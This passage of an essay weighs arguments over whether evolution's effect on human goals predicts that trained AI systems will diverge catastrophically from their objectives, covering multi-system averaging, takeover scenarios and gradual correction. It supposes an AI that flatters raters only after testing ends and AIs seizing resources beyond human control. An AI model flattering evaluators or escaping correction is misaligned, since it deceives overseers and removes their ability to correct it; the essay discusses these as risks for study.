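Cannell's critics say he has chosen the wrong measure. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, whether or not the population grows. The commenter TekhneMakre describes a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but slightly reduces everyone's reproduction. Suppose, for illustration, that each organism leaves 1.2 offspring when nobody has the gene. As the gene spreads, it reduces everyone's offspring by up to 30%, but carriers always leave 10% more than non-carriers. The gene therefore spreads until every organism has it and each leaves 1.2 × 0.7 × 1.1, or about 0.92, offspring. The population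 then shrinks, although selection favoured the gene at every step.

Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger groups and can protect them against such genes. His critics reply that this selection is much weaker than selection within a species. They also accuse him of seeing an extreme outcome, a planet full of humans, and only then deciding that evolution had been optimizing for it.

Both sides are right by their own measures. Humanity has multiplied enormously, and the Swedish couples who stopped at two reduced their genes' share of the next generation. Cannell's measure may be closer to what people want from AI, since they would care less about a system's private goal than about whether things went well overall. But most of humanity's growth happened when people could not easily have sex without conceiving, or when falling child mortality gave parents more of what they wanted.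 Two thirds of people now live where fertility is below replacement, so past growth does not show that the population will continue to thrive as people gain more control over reproduction.

The comparison also depends on how many AI systems there are. Cannell agreed that the risk of disaster would be fairly high with a single superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. But he expects many systems to share power, so that their different aims roughly cancel out while any concern for people remains. Suppose each system has a concern for people of strength 0.1 and peculiar aims of strength 1, and the peculiar aims of different systems point in unrelated directions. In the average of 10,000 systems, the peculiar aims shrink to about 0.01 (1/√10,000), while the concern for people is still 0.1. If all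 10,000 are copies of one model, however, they share the same peculiar aims, which stay at strength 1 in the average.

### A different goal and a catastrophic one

In his exchange with the commenter, Sotala distinguished two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weaker version, which holds that drives can outlast their usefulness, so developers cannot assume that a trained system will keep serving its objective in new conditions. But he rejects the stronger claim that the human record shows AI systems will by default depart from their objective by a catastrophic amount. The commenter replied that the argument had only ever depended on the weaker version.

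One clear example is enough to show that a trained objective need not become a system's goal. Humans are such an example if evolution is comparable to training. CoinRun is an example that doesn't depend on that comparison.

The claim that the difference would be catastrophic needs much more support. The human cases show that a goal can differ greatly from the trained objective, since most people want far fewer children than would maximise their fitness. But when a couple stops at two children, nobody is worse off in the way people would be if an AI disregarded them. Natural selection has no interests to harm, so the human cases cannot show how much a divergent goal harms whoever set the objective.

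Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill this gap by asking what would happen if AIs cared about kindness only in the way people care about fitness. They expect that, just as people invented birth control, such AIs would invent ways to satisfy their drive toward kindness without doing people any good. They also argue that a little real concern for people would not be enough, because an AI that cared mostly about something else might use nearly all available resources for that and keep a few humans in a reserve. This argument assumes that an AI could become powerful enough to take those resources and that nobody could stop it.

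Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have one chance to get a system's goals right, because mistakes can't be corrected once the system can defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many stages between a powerless system and an unstoppable one. They give Microsoft as an example of something that would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They think developers will be able to find and fix problems at these intermediate stages, as manufacturers did with cars and planes.

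Gradual progress helps only if the problems of a weak system resemble those of a strong one. The system that seeks high ratings gives careful answers until it learns to flatter, so a developer who tests it before then will find nothing to fix. If its first attempts at flattery are clumsy, she will get a warning. The human evidence on early warnings is mixed. People limited births by withdrawal and abstinence long before the pill, so a careful observer could have guessed what they would do with a better method. It is harder to find anything in the ancestral environment that would have suggested men would ignore sperm banks.
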